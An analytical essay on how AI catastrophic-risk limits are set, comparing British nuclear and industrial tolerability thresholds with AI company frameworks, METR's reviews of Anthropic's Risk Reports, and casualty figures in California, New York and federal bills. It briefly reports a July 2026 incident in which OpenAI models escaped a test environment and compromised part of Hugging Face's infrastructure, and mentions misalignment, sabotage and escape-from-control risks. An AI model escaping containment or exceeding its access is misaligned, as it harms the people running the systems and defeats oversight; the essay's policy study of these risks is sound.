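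Separating assessment from management would still be useful in AI, where the company that sells a model usually assesses it as well. An independent assessor has less reason to count every borderline slide as healthy. But the separation works only if the assessor gives the manager, such as a minister, something to weigh. If the minister is told only that the risk is "low", the assessor has already decided how much doubt is compatible with "low", and the minister may not realise there was a decision to make. The 1983 committee's guidelines would help because they would at least put the assessor's choices in writing.

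### The burden of proof

If nobody can narrow p down, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The model stays off the market if the company has to show that it is safe, but it can be released if a regulator has to show that it is dangerous. Choosing between these rules means judging whether it is worse to block a safe model or to allow a dangerous one.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, wanted companies to bear the burden for the most capable models. The article examined version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that sorted models into levels with increasingly strict safeguards. Kasirzadeh was concerned about false negatives, where a developer places a dangerous model in too low a level, and about red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Passing such a test guarantees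 little, because testers can't try every input and real attackers may be more inventive. The article recommended a wider safety margin and longer testing at the higher levels, even if this caused significant delay.

According to one critic, the policy has since moved in the other direction. Version 3 calls for Risk Reports every three to six months, but Anthropic says only that it will work towards comprehensive outside reviews of them (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin charged that this version had abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. If he is right, doubt alone no longer obliges the company to stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

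Some developers and government researchers want to use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in 1965. Safety cases seem to put the burden of proof on the developer, who has to make the argument. But in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the versions proposed for frontier AI treat a system as safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it at release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the argument. This matters for the burden of proof because a developer who only has to report finding no problems has a reason to look less hard.

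### What Dung adds

A further difficulty is defining what the tests should measure. Dung argues that many findings in AI alignment research, which aims to make systems pursue the goals their designers intend, are "mixed claims". The philosopher Anna Alexandrova uses this term for empirical claims in which the definition of a variable contains a value judgment. An example is "This training method makes chatbots more harmless". Researchers can measure harmlessness by asking paid raters which answers they prefer, but this assumes that the raters are good judges of harm. More data from the same raters would not test that assumption.

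Dung concludes that alignment research depends on values more than most sciences do, because it combines mixed claims with great uncertainty and results that directly affect which products companies release. None of the abstracts of the empirical studies Dung cites as examples identifies an assumption as ethical or normative, but the sample is small, and Dung concedes that only a full review of the literature could establish how common the omission is. Inductive risk affects both narrow weapons tests and claims about harmlessness, but the mixed-claims argument is weaker for the weapons tests, since people disagree less about what a working weapon is than about what counts as harmless.

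### METR's verdicts on Anthropic

Writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

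These statements are consistent because the first is a best guess about the risk and the second is about how much evidence supports that guess. A regulator who allows a model's release unless somebody shows it is dangerous could cite the first and approve. A regulator who blocks release until somebody shows the model is safe could cite the second and refuse. They could not determine from the review which rule to follow.

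METR agreed mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so its agreement gives little assurance about more capable successors. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

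METR had reached a similarly split verdict earlier in the year. Anthropic reported in February that there was very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. After reviewing the report, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence included a survey of how people used the model, which METR criticised because the sample was small and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In a separate review of the same model's sabotage risk, METR also relied partly on several weeks of use without a major incident. Evidence from public use is good evidence, but a company can't have it when deciding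 whether to release a model, and collecting it exposes the public to any risk the model poses.

Cotra, who works at METR, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can so outside scientists can form their own views. A catastrophe could harm outsiders, and they gain less than company employees do from going faster, so Cotra expects that standards they helped write would trade safety against speed very differently. Publishing the evidence comes close to what Jeffrey wanted, because evaluators would supply it and readers would judge for themselves how bad each kind of error would be.

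METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, shows how far off that is. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders with different views about F and M therefore cannot work out p for themselves.

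## How much risk is tolerable, and who has set the limit?

An outsider who could calculate the probability of an AI disaster would still need a limit to compare it with. Other dangerous industries have such limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where a failure that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur at most once in a billion flight-hours. The paper calls such a limit a risk threshold because it states how likely a harm of a given size is allowed to be. Britain's thresholds for nuclear power and heavy industry are especially useful for comparison because the regulator explained in writing where its numbers came from.

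### Britain's three bands

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, Sizewell B. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, publish guidelines on how much nuclear risk is tolerable. The response was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which HSE revised in 1992 after public comment and another inquiry. HSE sorts risks by a person's chance of being killed in a year:

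- Above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, the risk is unacceptable, and only exceptional reasons can justify it.
- Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the risk is tolerable if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable.
- Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable, and HSE would not usually ask for more precautions.

Unlike ISO/IEC, HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable" risk. For HSE, people tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit and want someone to keep reducing it, and they accept a risk when they will take it more or less as it is.

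HSE based the upper limit on risks people already put up with. The riskiest large groups of workers, such as miners at the coalface, faced about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year, so HSE made that the limit for workers. It then reasoned that the public should bear no more than a tenth of that risk, or 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average chance of dying in a traffic accident. This method is sensible, but nothing about reactors makes a tenth more correct than a fifth or a hundredth. Michael Barnes, who led an inquiry into a station at Hinkley Point, wanted 1 in 100,000. HSE adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, noting that they could broadly achieve it, and kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industrial plants in general.

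HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. The duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) influences operators more. It requires them to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It also mentioned a suggestion that operators might have to spend up to ten times the value of the benefit. Suppose a new valve would prevent an expected 0.2 deaths over the life of a plant. The benefit is worth £330,000, but an operator close to the unacceptable band might have to install the valve even if it cost £3.3 million.

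HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a general account of its methods, says that the boundaries between the bands reflect "the value preferences of stakeholders and the practicability of possible solutions". It adds that what is unacceptable in one society may be tolerable in another, and that what is tolerable may differ between peace and war. So HSE, which published these numbers, did not think they followed from evidence alone. For nuclear power, it left the weighing of benefits against risks to Parliament and the public.

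### Larger accidents must be rarer

A limit on each person's risk is not much use against catastrophes. If everyone on Earth had a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, about 800,000 people would die in a typical year. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of one event that killed everybody would give each person the same risk. Both would be just within the tolerable band, although hardly anyone would regard them as equally bad.

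Regulators plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. On this "F-N curve", F is the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. A limit drawn on the same graph slopes downwards, so larger accidents are allowed only at lower frequencies.

In 2001 HSE proposed one point for such a limit. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion derives from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the findings, and after safety improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE then generalised from that political judgment about one place. In practice the limit is less strict than this suggests. Estimates from the 2000s put about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites above it,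 and inspectors had instructions not to enforce reductions if the only problem was the risk of a large accident rather than the risk to particular individuals.

To get from one point to a whole line, somebody has to choose how quickly tolerance should fall as the number of deaths rises. The formula is

F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N)^a

where the exponent a sets the steepness of the line. If a is 1, tolerance falls in proportion to deaths, and if a is 2, it falls with their square.

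| Deaths in one event | Highest yearly frequency if a = 1 | Highest yearly frequency if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8 billion | about 1 in 10^12 | about 1 in 10^20 |

With an exponent of 1, an accident at any point on the line has the same expected toll, one death per century. An exponent of 2 suits someone who thinks badness grows faster than the death toll, perhaps because a very large disaster also destroys the hospitals and governments that would help survivors recover. For an accident that kills everyone alive, the two exponents give limits that differ by a factor of about 160 million. No experiment could show which exponent is right, because the exponent expresses how much worse one outcome is than another.

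Regulators in Britain and the Netherlands have chosen different exponents, although the two countries' chemical plants pose similar hazards. Britain's HSE assumed an exponent of 1 in its guidance to inspectors, and cited research that questioned giving large accidents any extra weight. The Netherlands has used an exponent of 2 in its guideline for hazardous sites, which allows accidents with ten deaths at a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year and accidents with a hundred deaths at 1 in 10 million a year.

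HSE never proposed extending its line to human extinction, and it warned that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and might not suit even a burst dam or a stadium crush. Nobody could test whether a product met a limit of 1 in 10^12. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which suggests a natural extinction rate of very roughly one in a million a year, far above both figures in the table. The extension is still a useful consistency check. Someone who would tolerate a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction from AI is accepting a risk about 80 million times higher than the extended British line allows, even with the gentler exponent, and ought to have a reason, such as very large benefits.

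### What AI companies use instead of a number

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate precautions. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that 27 countries and the European Union also announced that they would define thresholds before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris statement contained no thresholds. The companies' pledge let them define thresholds by what a model can do instead of by the likelihood of harm, and most of their frameworks rely on these capability thresholds.

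Capability thresholds are easier to test than limits on risk, but the same capability can pose very different levels of risk. Suppose a model gives each would-be attacker an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If ten people try each year, the model causes about one additional attack per century. If a thousand people try, it causes about one a year. The model would meet the same capability threshold in both cases. Koessler and colleagues list the number of malicious users, their resources and society's defences among the factors that capability measures omit. They also warn that a company may unknowingly set its thresholds for different capabilities, such as persuasion and autonomy, at different levels of risk.

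In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) related its practices to California's law and the EU code, and said that its older *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation. Under that framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". A model that reaches "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

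"Sufficiently minimized" sounds like the British standard "as low as reasonably practicable", but it includes neither a ceiling on risk nor a test of cost. A British operator must keep risk below a published ceiling and, even below it, must adopt any safety measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Two members of OpenAI's leadership could both apply the policy in good faith even if one accepted a hundred times as much risk as the other.

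### Marginal risk

Companies can also ask how much risk a model adds to the risk that already exists, which is called its marginal risk. The answer depends on the baseline, which might be a world without AI, what people can find through a search engine, or the models that rivals have already released.

There is a good argument for looking at marginal risk. If a freely available model already explains how to make a poison, withholding a second model that explains it equally well protects nobody and deprives honest users of whatever else the model can do. But comparing each new model only with existing ones sets no limit on the total risk. If the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1% and each new model adds a tenth of a percentage point, a company might reasonably call each addition small, but after ten releases the chance has doubled to 2%.

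Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope, and think it is especially dangerous for models whose weights anyone can download. Since nobody can recall published weights, each release permanently raises the baseline for the next. A fixed baseline avoids this problem because it does not move when a rival releases something dangerous. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI compared a model's help to novices seeking biological weapons with the tools available in 2021. But the developer still chooses the year, and could have chosen 1995 or 2025 instead.

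The same framework also covers what OpenAI might do if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a passage that Fortune (2025) reported had drawn criticism. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that any adjustment to the company's own requirements must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and that the company would keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The first condition tests marginal risk, so a company could meet it even if the overall risk was already far too high, as long as its own contribution was small. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Risk Reports should be candid about models that pose a risk in absolute terms but add little to the risk from competitors' models. Readers of such a report would learn how large the danger is, but they would still have to decide whether it is too large.

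### The European code

The EU's code of practice lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, but regulates how it decides. Measure 4.1 of the final text (European Commission, 2025) requires signatories to describe and justify "how they will determine whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". Systemic risks are, roughly, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.

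For the main risks, each company must define "appropriate", measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must also add a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people get around. The size of the margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk". Risk estimates may be numbers or words such as "moderate" or "critical".

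The code does constrain companies. A company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable under its own criteria, and it must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification before it puts the model on the market. But the requirement that those criteria ensure acceptable risk is circular, because the code defines acceptable risk only through the criteria themselves. An official at the AI Office who thought a company far too tolerant of risk could call its justification inadequate but could not point to a figure that the company had exceeded, whereas HSE can do so for a chemical plant.

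### Proposals for a limit

Koessler and colleagues want companies to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company would first set a limit on risk, then map the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to harm, and finally identify the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is one additional successful attack per thousand years, and analysts expect a hundred attempts a year. The model may then raise each attempt's chance of success by no more than 1 in 100,000, and testers can look for abilities that would raise it further. If analysts expect a thousand attempts a year, the maximum increase falls to 1 in a million.

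This method gives a capability threshold a stated reason, and people who disagree can say whether they object to the limit or to the estimate of how many people will try. The limit is still a value judgment. Koessler and colleagues say whoever sets it must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to deal with uncertainty. They encourage companies to experiment, but consider regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define the thresholds.

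Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, emphasize caution more. They ask for thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and leave a margin of safety. For instance, a developer that plans to publish a model's weights might set the limit halfway to a human expert's ability instead of at the expert's level. They do not think industry should set the limits alone, partly because risk tolerance differs between places. Infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be a catastrophe in a poorer one.

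Their own recommendations show how hard it is to go further. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they would call a model intolerable if it is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as the scientific literature. They define "substantial" only as greater than detectable. Their example of how a regulator might make thresholds more exact gives the percentages as x, y and z. This is understandable in a template for others to fill in, but people are likely to disagree about what those percentages should be.

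### Are AI limits weaker than older ones?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the more serious accusation that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about tolerable risk that belong to the public, and are setting thresholds below established safety practice. Their main concern is military AI, where they think talk of an arms race with China has become an excuse for lower standards. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, and society's decision-makers should then determine whether to take it.

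Khlaaf and Myers West contrast AI frameworks with the "safety integrity levels" that engineers use for critical equipment. At the strictest level, a safety function may fail no more than once in 10,000 times it is needed. AI developers claim, for example, that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying how likely a failure is allowed to be or what counts as a catastrophe. The comparison is fair on this point. Koessler and colleagues also found that regulators in other industries very rarely express risk thresholds in words alone.

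It is harder to establish that AI thresholds are lower, because only one side of the comparison has a number. Older industries also handled this less well than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. Britain opened its first commercial-scale nuclear power station in 1956 and did not publish tolerability limits until 1988. According to HSE, before Layfield's report people tended to treat the extent of industrial risks as a matter for experts, and some experts believed the public would rather not know. So it is not unusual for technologists to make the first decisions about a new technology. A better criticism is that the limits in AI companies' frameworks have had nothing like the public inquiries at which opponents of nuclear power could eventually challenge the proposed limits.

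Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, compare AI practice with established risk management, in which an organisation usually sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses any particular danger. They find that emerging practices for frontier AI are often out of line with established frameworks and may undermine them. They distinguish problems that experts do not yet know how to solve from problems where AI developers depart from established methods or fail to apply methods that everyone accepts, though they do not offer solutions. This distinction matters for the missing limits because a company can say how much risk it would accept without further research, even if research might improve estimates of AI risk.

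### Would a number be false precision?

Many people who work on AI risk would reply that a numerical limit would be falsely precise. If nobody can tell whether the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, nobody can tell whether it is below a limit of 1 in 50,000. Koessler and colleagues agree that current estimates are highly unreliable, and add that a numerical limit would give companies a reason to produce artificially low ones. They therefore want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. Raman and colleagues worry that assessors would focus on the dangers they can assign a probability to and neglect the rest.

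Nuclear engineers had a milder version of the same problem. HSE called its figures "unavoidably broad estimates". In 1988 it calculated that the chance of an uncontrolled release from a modern plant was about 1 in a million a year. It then allowed for human error and other factors it could not quantify, and concluded that the true figure was between that and 1 in 100,000. Engineers could keep the allowance to a factor of ten because they had records of how often pumps, valves and operators fail. AI evaluators have no comparable records, and their estimates might easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

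The objection is therefore strong against letting a single estimate decide whether a company may release a model, but much weaker against stating a limit. People can be clear about how much risk they are willing to accept even when they are unsure how large the risk is. A limit can also be useful with very rough estimates. If experts' figures for some danger range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 a year and the limit is 1 in a million, the model's risk is over the limit whichever expert is right.

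A test result is difficult to judge when the limit falls inside its confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data. Raman and colleagues mention two possible rules for tests of how much a model helps an attacker. A developer could compare the limit with the average result or with the upper end of the interval, which represents the worst case. Under the second rule, a model that passes on average may still have to wait for a larger study. If a regulator published a limit without choosing between these rules, companies could pick the more convenient one.

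## What do the figures for deaths and dollars in AI laws decide?

American AI laws put numbers on the size of a disaster but do not limit its probability. In California, a risk from a frontier model counts as catastrophic if the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. Britain's safety regulator paired its figure of 50 deaths with a maximum frequency, whereas California's lawmakers required only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A company therefore has to judge how small a chance of such harm it may ignore.

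### From "mass casualties" to 50 people

California's first attempt had no number for deaths. The June 2024 version of the bill, analysed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), counted harm from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon as critical only if the weapon caused "mass casualties". A cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a serious crime that a model committed on its own, had to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill also covered other grave harms of comparable severity, and it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of any of these. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether people used them in high-risk settings.

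The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, followed it in 2025 with SB 53, which requires companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk but doesn't prohibit them from releasing a risky model. The July version set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property", according to the same committee's *SB 53* (2025). The committee's later analysis of SB 53 (2025) shows that by September legislators had lowered the threshold for deaths and injuries to more than 50 people and excluded losses in share value.

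New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 casualties or $1 billion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The New York law now uses California's figures and also excludes lost share value. Illinois followed with SB 315. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal FRONTIER Act describes all three state laws as closely related and says the bill is meant to override them. The FRONTIER Act uses California's two figures, as does a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that leaked in October 2026.

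| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | What the figures help to trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Safeguards, and a ban on release if the risk is unreasonable |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Safeguards, and a ban on release if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Disclosure and reporting |
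| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Disclosure and reporting |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Disclosure, outside assessment and emergency suspension |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A court order blocking a model |

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. An attack that killed 500 people would have ten times the death toll in California's law and still fall short of OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's capability thresholds depend on this definition, because a model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI might defend the difference by saying that its framework can delay a product, while California's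 law mostly requires paperwork. But the law applies to OpenAI too, so the company must also explain publicly how it handles risks at the lower figure.

### Why 50 people, and why a billion dollars?

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group of experts, which advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond older technologies such as search engines. The committee's September analysis presents SB 53's definition as a way of following that advice. This explains why the definition lists abilities that once required an expert, such as making a pathogen or breaking into a secure network, but not why the threshold is 50 people instead of 100, since a comparison with search engines doesn't help lawmakers choose between those numbers.

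The same analysis lists thirteen ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents, including the exclusion of lost share value. It does not list the halving of the casualty figure, which widens the law. One plausible explanation is that supporters won the lower figure in return for lighter duties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls the thresholds a compromise between people worried about AI, who want them lower, and the industry, which wants them higher.

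A legislature can properly choose a number by bargaining, much as legislatures have done for speed limits and voting ages. But a number chosen this way mainly reflects how strong each side was at the time, and a later legislature that copies it is not deferring to a scientific finding.

California's law and the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, both provide for officials to review some numbers, but not the figures for casualties and damage. California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Under the House bill, a Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, taking inflation and other factors into account. The casualty and damage figures express a value judgment, so it may be right to leave them to elected lawmakers, but neither text requires lawmakers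 to revisit them.

### The implied price of a casualty

Setting 50 casualties beside $1 billion implies a price for each:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 50 = $20,000,000

US agencies already use a price like this, called the value of a statistical life, when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They base it on what people will give up for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value the Department of Transportation used for 2024.

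The department values 50 deaths at $685 million, so California's two thresholds are not wildly out of proportion. The July 2025 version implied only $10 million per casualty. Legislators then halved the casualty threshold and left the dollar threshold alone, which doubled the implied price and moved it from below the department's value to above it. They probably did not intend either price. The definition joins the two thresholds with "or", and dividing one by the other gives a meaningful price only if the drafters thought 51 casualties and a billion dollars of damage were about equally bad, when they may simply have chosen round numbers.

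Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports critics' complaint that Anthropic's draft would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts and "monetise human life". The complaint about monetising life applies equally to California's law and the FRONTIER Act, because any definition that counts both people and property implies some ratio between them. A drafter could avoid this by leaving out property, but then an attack that disabled a region's power grid for a week without killing many people might not count as a catastrophe. OpenAI's wording avoids an exact ratio only by being vague. It could mean 2,000 people and $900 billion, which implies $450 million per person, or 9,000 people and $200 billion, which implies about $22 million.

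Counting a serious injury the same as a death is more questionable. The Department of Transportation values an injury that it classes as "serious" at about a tenth of a life, and one that it classes as "critical" at about six tenths. On those weights, 51 serious injuries are about as bad as five deaths. Yet they would be enough to make an incident catastrophic in California, while 50 deaths would not, because the law requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. One practical argument for equal counting is that a company assessing a future attack can hardly predict how many victims would survive. People often forget that injuries count, and the committee's own summary of SB 53 shortens the test to "more than 50 deaths".

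The definition also does not add the two kinds of harm together. Suppose a cyberattack on a city's hospitals and water supply kills 40 people and does $900 million of damage. At the implied price of $20 million per casualty, the total harm is $1.7 billion, but the attack meets neither threshold.

A fixed dollar figure gives more weight to damage in rich places. A billion dollars is the value of a thousand houses worth $1 million each, or twenty thousand worth $50,000 each. An attack that made ten thousand poor families homeless could therefore fall below the threshold while an attack on a wealthy suburb exceeded it. The casualty figure does not have this bias, because each person counts equally. Inflation will also gradually lower the real threshold for damage. At 3% a year, a billion dollars in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys today.

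The exclusion of share values is easier to defend. A company's shares might lose $5 billion on the news of a breach that costs $200 million to repair, then recover within a month. If such losses counted, nervous investors could cause a modest incident to count as a catastrophe under the law. Part of the fall also reflects the expected cost of repairs, so counting both would count some of the damage twice. But a pensioner whose savings permanently lose half their value has suffered a real loss, and legislators added this exclusion to meet opponents' concerns.

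### How much does the exact number matter?

Any threshold separates some cases that are nearly the same, such as incidents with 49 and 51 casualties. For some dangers this matters little. Nobody can forecast the toll of an engineered disease to within a few dozen people, and a pathogen that could kill 40 could usually kill 400 if it reached a busier place. An assessor who takes biological weapons seriously would probably reach the same conclusion if the threshold were 20 or 200.

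The figure matters more for harms that are naturally limited in size, such as an attack on one hospital or one chemical plant. It also matters because the law doesn't count harm from incidents below the threshold, however likely they are. If one model has a 90% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 40 people, and another has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 100, the expected toll is 36 deaths for the first and one for the second. But only the second model can pose a catastrophic risk under the definition, and only if somebody judges a 1% chance to be material.

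### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on October 16, 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, exceeded California's figures, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce Department officials would need to bring the case before a federal judge themselves. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

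Popular objections quickly focused on the figures. *Tell Congress*, a petition on the campaign site Civic Shout, called the bill a "50-death AI safety gamble" and argued that nobody would let drug companies decide how many people must come to harm before regulators can stop a dangerous drug. But it acknowledged that the threshold concerns predicted harm, so the government would not have to wait for 50 people to die.

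Policy specialists objected more to the procedure. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. He thought the bill would probably make such an order harder to get than it is under existing law, partly because it would stop state courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits, since they would need no licence. Hashim did find some of the bill's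 provisions, including those on company security and on models that escape containment, better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. He said the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices, and that the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law. He said the risk threshold was "pulled directly from existing standards in California law" and would not absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools, but that it was "still probably time to re-evaluate" it. He promised new wording on how far the bill would override state laws, but offered only further dialogue on the threshold.

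The reply is accurate about where the figures came from, and Anthropic had supported SB 53, but the figures' origin is a less convincing reason for using them. California attached them to a duty to publish and report, and its legislators did not have to decide when a court should be able to stop a model. Mowshowitz adds that the complaints about high thresholds were just as valid before events made them easier to press. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A breach like that can be an important warning even if it injures nobody.

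### Does a threshold approve of the harms below it?

The best defence of the figures is that a threshold for using a legal power does not declare smaller harms acceptable. The consultant Neely (2026) makes this point in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, although he also asks whether the companies that would be subject to the power should be proposing the number. American rules on hospital data breaches support this defence. Hospitals must promptly tell the federal health department about a breach that affects 500 or more patients. They can report smaller breaches once a year, but nobody takes this to mean that smaller breaches are acceptable.

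This defence works well for California. SB 53 leaves the ordinary law of murder, negligence and defective products in place, so a company whose model contributes to ten deaths can still face lawsuits or prosecution. Whether or not the figure is reached, a developer must also report losing control of a frontier model if one person suffers a bodily injury as a result. An escape that injures nobody, like the one that reached Hugging Face, might not qualify under SB 53, whereas the FRONTIER Act makes loss of control reportable even if nobody gets hurt.

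The defence is weaker if a bill limits the other ways of preventing smaller harms. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. Cimino says the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. Those leave some room for other action, but they exist for different purposes. The FRONTIER Act has a narrower clause that makes its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

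Liability also works mainly after the event. If officials expect a model to help kill 30 people, a lawsuit may compensate the families, and fear of one may make the company act sooner, but neither gives officials the power to stop the model. If a law allows suspension above 50 casualties and only compensation below, it reflects a judgment that preventing those 30 deaths is not worth giving the government that power. This value judgment is contested, and people who distrust the government have serious grounds for supporting it. Mowshowitz, who wants officials to be able to take a model down first and argue later, concedes that they might abuse the power or the threat of it.

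### The same figure for a report and a shutdown

The answer does change when the figure triggers a power to block instead of a duty to report, because the two remedies have very different costs. Suppose that a report costs a company $1 million and that suspending a popular model for 45 days costs the company and its users $2 billion. If the harm is valued at $1 billion, the report is worthwhile when it has more than a one in 1,000 chance of preventing the harm. The suspension would not be worthwhile even if the harm were certain. This reasoning supports a higher figure for blocking than for reporting, but most of the critics want the opposite.

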